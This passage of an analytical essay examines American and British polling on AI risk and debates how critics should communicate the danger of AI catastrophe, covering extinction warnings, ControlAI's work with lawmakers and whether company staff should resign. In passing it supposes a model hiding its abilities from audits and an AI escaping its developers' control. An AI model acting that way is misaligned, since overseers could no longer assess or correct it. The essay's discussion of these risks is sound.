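| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

According to a footnote in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the 2021 question was worded differently, describing AI as programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech. The change in wording hardly affects the trend, because the 2022 result, which used the current wording, was almost the same.

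Concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The one-sentence statement on extinction appeared during that period, but that was also when millions of people first tried ChatGPT. The national figure has barely moved in the three years since, despite many more warnings. Those warnings seem neither to have made the country steadily more anxious, as some critics hoped, nor to have backfired.

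The total has stayed level, but since 2023 concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The share of the older group who were more excited than concerned barely changed, from 7% in 2023 to 8% in 2026, so most of those who moved must have gone to the middle answer. They are the clearest example in the series of a group becoming less worried, but nothing in the survey links this to anything the critics said.

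Pew's question is also about daily life, so a parent worried about homework and a researcher worried about extinction could give the same answer. The responses can show whether the public has turned against AI in general, but not whether people accept the critics' main claim.

Opinion in other countries doesn't necessarily follow the American pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, but anxiety rose too.

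### Fear of extinction

The polling firm YouGov has asked Americans more directly how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In about April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs reports that the figure was 36% among 1,110 adults in late 2024. According to YouGov (2025), it was 37% in March 2025 and 43% among 1,112 people that June.

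The six-point rise between the March and June 2025 polls is barely larger than the margin of error. The June poll had a margin of about four points, and if the March poll had the same, the margin for the difference between them would be about 5.7 points (4 × √2). Fear of extinction was also no higher in June 2025 than two years earlier. The drop in between could mean that the first shock wore off, or the 2023 figure may have been unusually high because the question came after two others in a very short poll.

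Android Central reports that in an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for people to control. But 60% thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change. At least 13% must therefore have thought both destruction and these benefits likely (53 + 60 − 100), and the true overlap was probably larger, so some people accepted both the critics' warning and the optimists' promises.

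After Coxon resigned in September 2026, a Public First poll of 2,064 adults for Politico found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, attributes the difference between this result and the Yahoo poll's to the week of the resignation. The figures don't establish that, because the two questions were worded differently. Someone who puts the chance of destruction at 20% could call it a moderate risk in the Politico poll and unlikely in the Yahoo poll without changing their mind. Both polls do show that a majority will agree with a grave statement about AI when a pollster offers one.

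### How important people think AI is

People can agree that AI is dangerous in a few seconds and without committing to anything, so their agreement is weak evidence of how highly they rank the issue against others. That ranking matters to campaigners because, as Trippenbach and colleagues explain, elites and institutions mostly determine what governments do about issues the public doesn't rank highly.

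In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to take more interest in AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. AI ranked low among the problems it asked about. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) nevertheless described the public as "ready to mobilize", because people had begun to expect AI to worsen their own lives, for instance by eroding relationships. Five groups seemed closest to taking action. The public may be ready to mobilize, but this is a prediction about what people will do, and AI's low ranking is a reason for caution.

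A year later Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, which placed it ahead of immigration and energy security. This is weak evidence of a rise since the Seismic survey, because the countries were different and asking about the next five years favours a technology that most people expect to matter more later than it does now.

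Blue Rose Research offers a better measure of change because it has asked the same question over time. It shows people lists of issues and asks which is the most important facing America, using the same best-and-worst method that Trippenbach and colleagues used to test messages. In March 2026, AI ranked only 30th of 40 issues, but it was gaining importance faster than any other issue the firm tracked (*Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution*, 2026).

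Survey questions that mention AI can exaggerate how much AI matters to people. In another March survey by Blue Rose, 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year, and 56% were concerned about this happening because of AI. Losing a job because of AI can't be more likely than losing one for any reason, so mentioning AI seems to have raised the number.

### The jump in September 2026

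Blue Rose then found that AI's salience rose more in one week of September 2026 than in the whole previous year, a finding Tyler Johnston cited in his account of the backlash against Coxon. By mid-September AI ranked 22nd, about level with crime, according to Blue Rose pollster David Shor (reported in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*).

AI's rise in the ranking is some evidence against the claim that extinction warnings can't mobilise people, because the news that week was about extinction. The message test in which extinction came last used short texts with no news story attached. Coxon gave the same warning while leaving a well-paid job, and the press covered it for days. People may respond to what the speaker gives up as well as to the warning itself.

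After climbing eight places in September, AI still ranked behind 21 other issues. The gaps between neighbouring issues may be small, so this could reflect a modest change in how people answered. The climb suggests that extinction warnings can raise concern, but does not show whether they lead to action.

SmarterArticles argues that action was missing. Its main evidence is a London march on 28 February 2026 that drew about 300 people, very few for a danger that half the public says it believes in. The campaign group PauseAI called it the largest protest ever organised specifically around AI safety. However, the march took place six months before Coxon resigned, so it can't show how people responded to him. The post also notes that AI was not among the 16 worries in a Gallup survey that March, but Gallup supplied the list, so respondents couldn't have chosen AI however much they feared it.

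It is unclear whether the rise lasted. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Gallup, 29 October 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes a poll in which the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI. In the poll that required voters to name one top issue, almost nobody chose AI.

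These three results don't show whether AI kept the places it gained or lost them again. An issue in 22nd place would probably be almost nobody's first choice, so the results would look much the same either way. Only a later ranking from the same Blue Rose question could show which happened.

### Do Americans want the future AI companies describe?

Late in 2026 Blue Rose asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about outcomes that AI companies regard as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, published the results on 28 November:

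| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Only 20% welcomed a world without work. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right". She argues that the companies are asking people to accept a serious chance of extinction in exchange for a future that most of them don't want. She suspects people sense that they would lose the bargaining power their labour gives them.

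If she is right, optimists would gain little by convincing people that superintelligence won't cause extinction, because those people would still dislike the thought of living under it. But the poll doesn't show that the public has moved towards the critics. People can object to a world run by machines because they enjoy their jobs, or while thinking that such a world is impossible. Many technology optimists don't want machines to govern either, and would presumably have answered with the majority.

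People can also interpret questions about imaginary futures differently. "A world without work" may suggest leisure to one person and eviction to another. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that usually defends new technology, had already attacked Blue Rose in March for emphasising a "science-fiction hypothetical", the finding that 69% expected an AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful. ITIF also objected to the firm's testing of a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure with no credible basis. The second complaint is a good reason to distrust the advertisement, but it doesn't affect answers to questions that never mentioned the figure. The first is a stronger objection here, though companies that promise such futures have little reason to complain when a pollster asks about them.

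### Democrats and Republicans

Republicans and Democrats have moved closer together on Pew's general question about whether people are more concerned or excited about AI. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a repost of a Pew analysis, puts the more concerned share at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, which matches the June 2025 survey. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021.

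The parties' similar levels of concern in June 2025 could reflect agreement, or Democrats could have been in the process of overtaking Republicans. The national figure hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so Democratic concern probably rose while Republican concern fell. If those trends continued after June 2025, Democrats would now be clearly more worried. Pew's August 2026 article gives results by age but not by party, so it can't show whether that happened.

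Polls from September 2026 give very different impressions depending on the question. Politico's poll compared Kamala Harris's 2024 voters with Donald Trump's. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey from 18 to 21 September, a few days after Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

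| Answer | Source | Democrats (or Harris voters) | Republicans (or Trump voters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | Hashim and colleagues | 17% | 17% |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 29% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI* | 4% | 40% |

Large majorities in both parties put safety first, so a politician who wanted to regulate AI would not be defying most Republican voters. The 24-point gap in YouGov's survey is in how serious people think the risks are, and a Republican who thinks they are "somewhat serious" falls outside the 29% but may still want a law. The gap may not be specific to AI, since Gallup found that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues before the election. Supporters of the party out of power often think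 the country is in worse trouble than supporters of the governing party do.

Even so, 24 points is a large gap. It could be an early sign of polarisation, but one survey can't show whether opinion has moved. That would require asking supporters of both parties the same question again.

The last row of the table shows the widest gap, as expected for a question that names Trump. The share of Republicans who were undecided is more revealing. In that survey, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's work as president and almost none were unsure, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. Many of his supporters had evidently not yet adopted his position on AI as part of supporting him.

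Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI. On 15 September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* (Rasmussen Reports) gave Democrats a significant advantage. A later poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% in the same poll thought AI was moving too fast, with concern in both parties, and 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on AI.

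### The comparison with climate change

Critics have long worried that opinion on AI could divide by party, as it did on climate change. In *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (2013), the political scientist Deborah Guber studied that division over global warming. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post by someone who takes the risk from AI seriously, cites Guber's work to warn that around half the American public became more sceptical of global warming even as the evidence and expert opinion converged. The writer doubts that arguments backfired on individual listeners, and suggests it is more likely that people reason their way towards the beliefs of those around them because they gain socially by sharing them.

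If that explanation is right, a warning can make every listener slightly more worried and still lead to polarisation. This only requires one party's politicians and commentators to treat the warning as the other side's cause. Experiments on individual readers, such as those by Hoes and Gilardi, would not detect this, because they don't reproduce people's discussions of a headline with their friends.

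Both subjects involve a technical danger that ordinary people can't check for themselves, a profitable industry, and remedies that require governments to regulate that industry. Attacks that tie AI safety to the "woke left" encourage conservatives to see warnings about AI as something their opponents believe.

But voters receive much more mixed signals about AI. Hashim and colleagues note that Barack Obama, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon were all urging their parties to give AI more attention. While Trump dismissed the danger, his vice-president, JD Vance, told companies to stop if they were building "Frankenstein". Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan, said AI development had to slow down. The heads of the leading AI companies were also asking for a slower pace, whereas few oil executives have ever called for lower oil sales.

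Disagreement among AI experts makes the comparison with climate change less reassuring. Climate scientists increasingly agreed, but that didn't stop the public from dividing along party lines. On AI, a politician on either side can quote a Turing Award winner, which might make it easier for each party to settle on its own experts. The main thing preventing a similar divide at present may be that party leaders haven't split into two camps, and they could do that fairly quickly.

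### What else could have changed people's minds

These trends can't show what the public debate caused, because too much else was happening. According to McClain and Park, the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71% between 2024 and 2026. Among adults under 30, the group whose general concern rose most, it went from 61% to 73%. People could worry about their jobs without having read an open letter about superintelligence, like the Minnesota truck driver quoted by Ortutay and Sanders, who imagines driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

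Data centres gave people another reason to dislike AI. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the previous year. AI also became more capable, and by March 2026 a slight majority told Quinnipiac University (2026) that it was developing faster than they had expected. Incidents such as the one at Hugging Face made some of the critics' scenarios easier to believe.

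These influences could also conceal a backfire. Pew's figure has stayed level since 2023, but it would also have done so if news about jobs had raised concern by ten points and irritation with the critics had lowered it by ten. It is equally possible that warnings raised concern while growing comfort with everyday chatbots lowered it. The level figure is evidence against a very large backfire, since an equally large influence would have had to offset it, but it is compatible with a small effect in either direction.

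The September jump is easier to connect to the warnings because it happened so fast. Job fears and electricity bills don't usually change much in a week, but Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei's essay and Trump's reply all came within seven days, and each put AI back in the news. Daily interviews with fresh random samples would show whether the jump began before the essay appeared on 12 September or only after Trump replied. They still couldn't separate the effect of what Coxon said from the effect of increased news coverage of AI.

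## How should the risk of AI catastrophe be communicated?

People who think AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about how to warn others. Some start with extinction and some with lost jobs, while others think researchers at AI companies should resign before expecting anyone to listen. No published experiment seems to have compared these approaches on the same audience and recorded what people did afterwards, so much of the advice is based on campaigners' accounts of their own work. The best-documented campaign used the word "extinction" with British lawmakers, 125 of whom had signed its statement by May 2026.

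### Saying the extreme claim plainly

Nate Soares argues for bluntness in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written in 2025, a few months before his book with Yudkowsky came out. He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who sounds ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone teaches the audience to find the belief shameful. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest concern any of them raised was that a future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

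Soares's main evidence is the praise that early readers gave the book, even though the book doesn't soften its claim. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time to read it. Soares admits that the sample is partly filtered, since most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. In a post marking the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) add that it became an instant bestseller and won praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon.

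This shows that a blunt book can find prominent admirers, but not that bluntness persuades more people than caution would, because nobody sent the same readers a milder book. Some readers could also have thought the book was nonsense and declined politely, and Soares would have counted them with the people who were too busy.

Soares had earlier disagreed about caution with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, the friend concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians were treating AI rules as red tape for an ordinary industry. He thinks people who really believed that everyone might die would not propose annual paperwork, and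 that listeners notice the mismatch and start looking for a hidden motive.

He concedes that the veto was consistent with both theories. The book's endorsements later surprised the friend, who still wasn't sure that a bolder bill would have done better in 2023.

Soares uses "courage" to refer to the content of a message, and he accepts that arrogance can annoy people and cause a backlash. Some people who share his fears think his advice makes it easier for speakers to be arrogant. They argue that a speaker who acts as if the danger is obvious will put off an audience that doesn't find it obvious.

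### What British lawmakers signed

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has tried the blunt approach on a larger scale. Andrea writes in *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* that it aims to tell lawmakers what is at stake "without mincing words". When its staff first showed their campaign statement to MPs and their aides, they repeatedly heard that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez says in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she sometimes believed this herself. But by February 2026, more than 100 members of the British and devolved parliaments had signed the statement.

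The text is milder than the campaign's reputation suggests. It reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, without stating that view as its own. It then praises specialised AI for helping growth and public services, warns that superintelligent systems would compromise security, and asks the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI. A lawmaker could sign all of this while thinking extinction unlikely. The signatures are therefore good evidence that the word "extinction" doesn't frighten lawmakers away, but weaker evidence that they accept what Soares wants people to say.

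lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, written with a co-author, compares the campaign with eight others. About 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. The total of 125 in 16 months works out at roughly 94 a year, about twice the rate of Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. Only 93 of ControlAI's signatories sit at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so it had recruited fewer than 50 MPs in a longer period.

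That comparison is a little unfair to ControlAI. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and 61% public support for a referendum already, while ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts and an issue few members had heard of. The assessment also has a declared conflict of interest. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft.

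A fairer test of bluntness would give half the lawmakers a statement with the extinction sentence and the other half the same statement without it. ControlAI's record can't show whether mentioning extinction gained signatures, lost them or made no difference.

The signatures are also far from producing a law. The AI industry concentrates on ministers, and lgonza counts at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings for companies and their allies over a similar period, and about one for ControlAI. In March 2026 supporters of the campaign proposed an amendment that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has also introduced a ControlAI bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, but Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out that bills of that type very rarely become law.

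García Martínez also changed her briefings after a member interrupted one to ask what to do about the danger, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now brings up practical next steps much earlier. This change agrees with the health research in which frightening messages work better on people who think they can act, and it takes almost no effort to try.

### Starting with jobs and children

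Trippenbach and colleagues favour starting with harms that people can connect to their own lives. In their message test, jobs and children ranked first and extinction last. This approach appeals to campaigners because the audience already cares about these harms. For example, a parent can worry about what a chatbot is telling a teenager without having a theory of machine goals.

Different worries call for different remedies. Someone who fears losing a job may want retraining or a tax on automation, and neither would stop a company from training a model it can't control. A campaign that appeals to such fears could win the public over and get a law that does nothing about the danger its founders had in mind. Soares therefore considers these messages useless at best.

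Hiding the main reason for a request is also an ethical problem. Suppose a campaigner believes that extinction is by far the best reason to slow AI down, but hands out leaflets that mention only jobs because jobs poll better. Even if every sentence is true, the leaflet misleads readers about the campaigner's motive, and they might have judged the request differently if they had known it. García Martínez tells advocates not to make arguments that others can't repeat, and warns that people who change their message to suit each party lose the trust of both. Opponents will also look for the hidden reason. The Dossier's attack on Humans First was effective mainly where it described who had helped to create the group.

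The best reply is that the lesser worries are real. A person can fear extinction most and still be sincerely troubled by lost jobs and by what chatbots do to children. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking can honestly begin with the patient's cough if the doctor also mentions cancer, and a critic can likewise begin with jobs and go on to extinction. It would be deceptive to leave out the main reason, or to deny it when someone asks. Groups with different priorities can also honestly campaign on different risks, because a trade union that campaigns about jobs is worried about jobs.

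Blunt warnings can also be dishonest. A speaker who puts the chance of extinction at 10% but tells an audience that everyone is going to die misleads them at least as badly as the leaflet did.

### Refusing to choose between present and future harms

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, a 2023 paper by Thorburn and others, recommends no longer treating present and future harms as rival causes. Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines don't distract readers from present harms supports this. ControlAI's experience suggests that present harms can even lead people to consider future ones. García Martínez reports that after AI tools began producing sexualised fake images on a large scale, some parliamentarians doubted that existing laws were adequate and wanted to understand the subject better.

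Some remedies also serve both purposes. A minister could use the emergency shutdown power in the British amendment against a criminal's AI or one that had escaped its developers' control. The amendment covers disrupted infrastructure, damage to national security and large-scale harm to human life, and it would require ministers to report on possible causes, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

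But this works only where the remedies overlap. An audit for racial bias in hiring software wouldn't detect a model that was hiding its abilities, and a pause in training new models would leave the biased software in use. Campaigners who get only an hour with a minister still have to choose which remedy to ask for.

### Answering objections, preferably in writing

Communication researchers have studied for decades whether speakers should raise objections to their own position. In *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, a 1999 review of earlier experiments, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that stated and refuted objections were somewhat more persuasive than messages that ignored them. Outside advertising, messages that mentioned objections without refuting them were less persuasive than messages that ignored them.

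The limited evidence about AI fits this pattern. Objections seemed to hurt the case in the AI Impacts survey, where nobody answered them, but not at Harvard, where Soares did. The advice therefore depends on having good answers, since a critic who raises the best objection to the case and answers it badly may do worse than one who never mentions it.

Writing gives people time to find those answers. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026), two people who disagreed about where to spend money and effort exchanged statements in private and revised them until neither wanted further changes. They say they convinced each other on many points and their positions converged a lot. This is a modest success, because both already wanted to reduce the risk from AI, and they had used the same method in an earlier debate without converging. The method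 would be worth trying with someone like Pinker, whose open letters were public from the start, so he had to consider an audience whenever he conceded a point.

In an essay from the 2010s, Alexander gave a theoretical reason for preferring argument to showmanship. He called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, while rhetoric and violence work equally well for everyone. People who are wrong about AI can use a witty insult as easily as people who are right. However, debate can only help the people who follow it, and few will read two ten-thousand-word letters.

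### Who should deliver the warning

Soares recommends citing authorities. He suggests asking dismissive listeners what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't. ControlAI's statement opens with the same authorities. It isn't clear that citing them helps with the general public, though. An appeal to expert opinion did badly in the AI Impacts survey, and warnings from company heads didn't move the conservatives in the Engagious groups.

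When company heads warn of AI catastrophe, many people suspect them of advertising, so academics are alternative messengers. Against that suspicion, Alexander cites a survey of mostly academic researchers in which 72% said safety research needed higher priority.

Lawmakers seem to listen to other lawmakers. García Martínez found the first ten or so supporters the hardest to win, because each was taking a risk alone. The next few dozen signed steadily, one briefing at a time. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing their colleagues to the campaign, and recruitment became much easier. Thorburn and his co-authors would call some of these people "surprising validators", since a Conservative who hears the warning from another Conservative can't easily dismiss it as a Labour cause. Emails from the public had less direct effect. The campaign's British subscribers sent politicians more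 than 10,000, and lgonza attributes only about five to ten signatures to these emails alone, though they may have helped to secure meetings.

The growth could have other causes. Fake images were in the news, AI was improving quickly, and ControlAI's staff were getting better at their job. García Martínez mentions the first two herself.

She also disagrees slightly with Soares about how critics should speak. He wants them to speak with authority, while she thinks confidence doesn't set anyone apart in a parliament full of people trying to influence its members. She advises advocates to show command of the details, say how certain they are, and admit when a question is outside their expertise. A speaker can follow both pieces of advice by being plain about the size of the danger and careful about everything else, unless they are unsure how large the danger is.

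### Should people in AI companies stop and speak out?

An employee who warns about AI while continuing to build it sends a confusing message. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 31 October 2026) attacks one solution. Alexander coined "SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", for a view he thought had become too popular among people worried about AI. As he describes it, the view holds that a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if its rivals won't. Employees who share the worry must quit, even if they work on safety and consider their company better than the others. The view also holds that a country that recognises the danger must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if a rival such as China races on. Alexander says the view includes no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

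Alexander also wants a global pause, which he hopes would last decades, and calls this Plan A. Plan C is his fallback if governments don't agree to one. The leading companies that care about safety would pause together for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allowed, perhaps two months or six. They would spend that time making their most advanced systems safe, then release them just before the rivals caught up. Alexander calls this dangerous but can't think of anything better for that situation. The plan requires the careful companies to be ahead and to have good safety teams, so he worries that mass resignations would wreck it.

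The argument can be written as a sum:

chance of survival = P(pause) × survival with a pause + (1 − P(pause)) × survival with the fallback

Suppose a pause has a 20% chance of happening, and people would have a 90% chance of surviving with a pause and a 50% chance under the fallback without one. The overall chance of survival is then 58% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5). If public resignations raised the chance of a pause to 25% but cut survival under the fallback to 40%, the overall chance of survival would fall to 52.5%. If they cut survival under the fallback only to 48%, the overall chance would rise slightly, to 58.5%.

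A pessimist about Plan C, the fallback, would judge the same resignations differently. Someone who gives Plan C only a 10% chance of working starts with a 26% overall chance of success. Even if resignations halved Plan C's chance, the overall chance would rise slightly, to about 26.3%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely Plan C is to work, which no study of audiences can settle.

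Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied two days later in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He presumes that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" to carry on. He grants Alexander's strongest point, that a pause probably won't happen and that much of humanity's chance lies in the fallback. But he thinks Alexander exaggerates the conflict between the plans, because persuading companies, educating politicians and informing the public help with both.

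Mowshowitz accepts that extreme forms of the strategy could damage the fallback. He expects reasonable forms to help it, though he says the direction of the effect is unclear. He also argues that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but that not every person or group has to. Alexander thinks resignations weaken the fallback and add little or nothing to the chance of a pause, while Mowshowitz thinks they may improve both.

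Others doubted that many people hold the view Alexander describes. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a more limited plan: one company stops training its most powerful models, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes training if no other company follows. The company would lose some of its lead but stay in the race. Alexander's argument is much weaker against this plan than against a permanent exit.

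Alexander also had supporters. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies can take costly precautions only if they are ahead, so a pause by the leaders would let others catch up and push everyone towards riskier choices. The company Mechanize sponsored the post. Decker promises that his views are independent of the sponsor, but this is unlikely to reassure readers who suspect the industry of paying its defenders.

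Coxon's resignation is the best evidence that quitting can raise awareness, and Mowshowitz says that it "obviously works". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention after Coxon's post, but add that company heads, who hadn't quit, contributed to it by calling for a slowdown. Hubinger was still at Anthropic when he said that Coxon was correct. If every employee who agreed with Coxon had already left, nobody inside could have confirmed the account. The episode is better evidence that some should leave and others stay than that everyone should leave.

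A resignation doesn't guarantee attention either. Benton (2026) wrote *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* about two weeks after leaving to join the evaluator METR. Benton had planned to explain the decision in detail later, but Coxon's post persuaded Benton to do it at once. One person's departure can evidently encourage another to speak, but journalists may become less interested as more people resign.

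People also disagree about whether to involve the public at all. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, says some treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that might do anything once awake. She thinks this fear is exaggerated, partly because she considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. People who expect AI to cure diseases soon would reject that comparison, so her argument will mostly persuade those who already share her view of the danger.

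At the end of November, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a more personal objection, as Alexander had been one of his heroes since his teens. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that Plan C contradicts Alexander's older principle of treating others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He says each company can tell itself that it is the good one and must therefore win. He adds that outsiders hear that superintelligence could destroy the world within three years, see the speakers building it at full speed, and wonder whether they have found "some kind of death cult".

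*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the analogies Alexander gave in his answer on X. He wrote that he supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out, and that he hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender. Pace replies with analogies in which the better side's weapon is just as deadly. In one, a company is already building a doomsday device, and a rival safety company starts building its own because its staff are more upstanding.

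Which set of analogies fits depends on the careful company's AI. Staying resembles defending Ukraine if that AI would probably be safe, and working on the doomsday device if it would probably kill everyone too. An employee who stays can at least explain which of these they believe and what would make them leave, which would answer Vitalik's puzzled outsider better than silence.

### Do radicals help moderates?

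Campaigners who want a total ban might make those who want safety tests look reasonable, or they might make everyone who worries about AI look mad. Researchers who study other movements call this the radical flank effect. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. People supported the same moderate group more when the movement also had a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but a radical agenda did not have this effect.

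A real protest produced a similar pattern. Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. Markus Ostarek and colleagues found that people who had become more aware of the group also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which uses conventional methods (*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, 2024). The study did not randomly assign who heard about the protest, so something else may have changed both awareness and support.

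Radicals may themselves lose support by using extreme tactics. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found across several experiments that actions such as blocking roads reduced support for the movement that carried them out.

These results don't transfer easily to AI, because the best-known AI radicals have extreme demands but use ordinary tactics. Yudkowsky, for example, writes books. If extreme demands have no effect by themselves, his won't make Amodei's proposals look milder. Extreme tactics might, but it would be reckless to test that through sabotage. Critics can also be hurt by each other's reputations, as Alexander was when Pinker brought up Yudkowsky's proposal about bombing data centres.

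Moderates may also harm radicals. If Soares is right about SB 1047, politicians conclude from a modest bill that the danger is modest, and the next person who mentions extinction has to explain why others asked for so little. This effect would be hard to detect in the flank experiments, which measure the popularity of moderate groups.

### The strategies side by side

| Strategy | Intended audience | Best evidence | Main weakness |
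|---|---|---|---|
| State the danger of extinction plainly | Lawmakers and newcomers | 125 British lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement, according to lgonza | Nobody tested a milder version, and the statement itself is fairly mild |
| Start with jobs and children | The general public | These themes ranked first in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues | It can hide the speaker's main reason and lead to laws that miss the danger |
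| State objections and answer them | Undecided listeners | O'Keefe's review of persuasion experiments | A weak answer may do more harm than silence |
| Choose messengers the audience trusts | Partisans and lawmakers | Recruitment sped up after lawmakers began introducing colleagues, as García Martínez reports | Other events could explain the growth |
| Exchange arguments in writing | Opponents and well-informed readers | Herd and cousin_it moved closer together | Few people read long exchanges, and these two already shared a goal |
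| Treat present and future harms together | Researchers, campaigners and officials | Extinction headlines didn't reduce concern about present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments | Many remedies help with only one kind of harm |
| Resign from an AI company and speak out | The public, the press and former colleagues | Attention surged after Coxon resigned | It may remove careful people from the companies that most need them |
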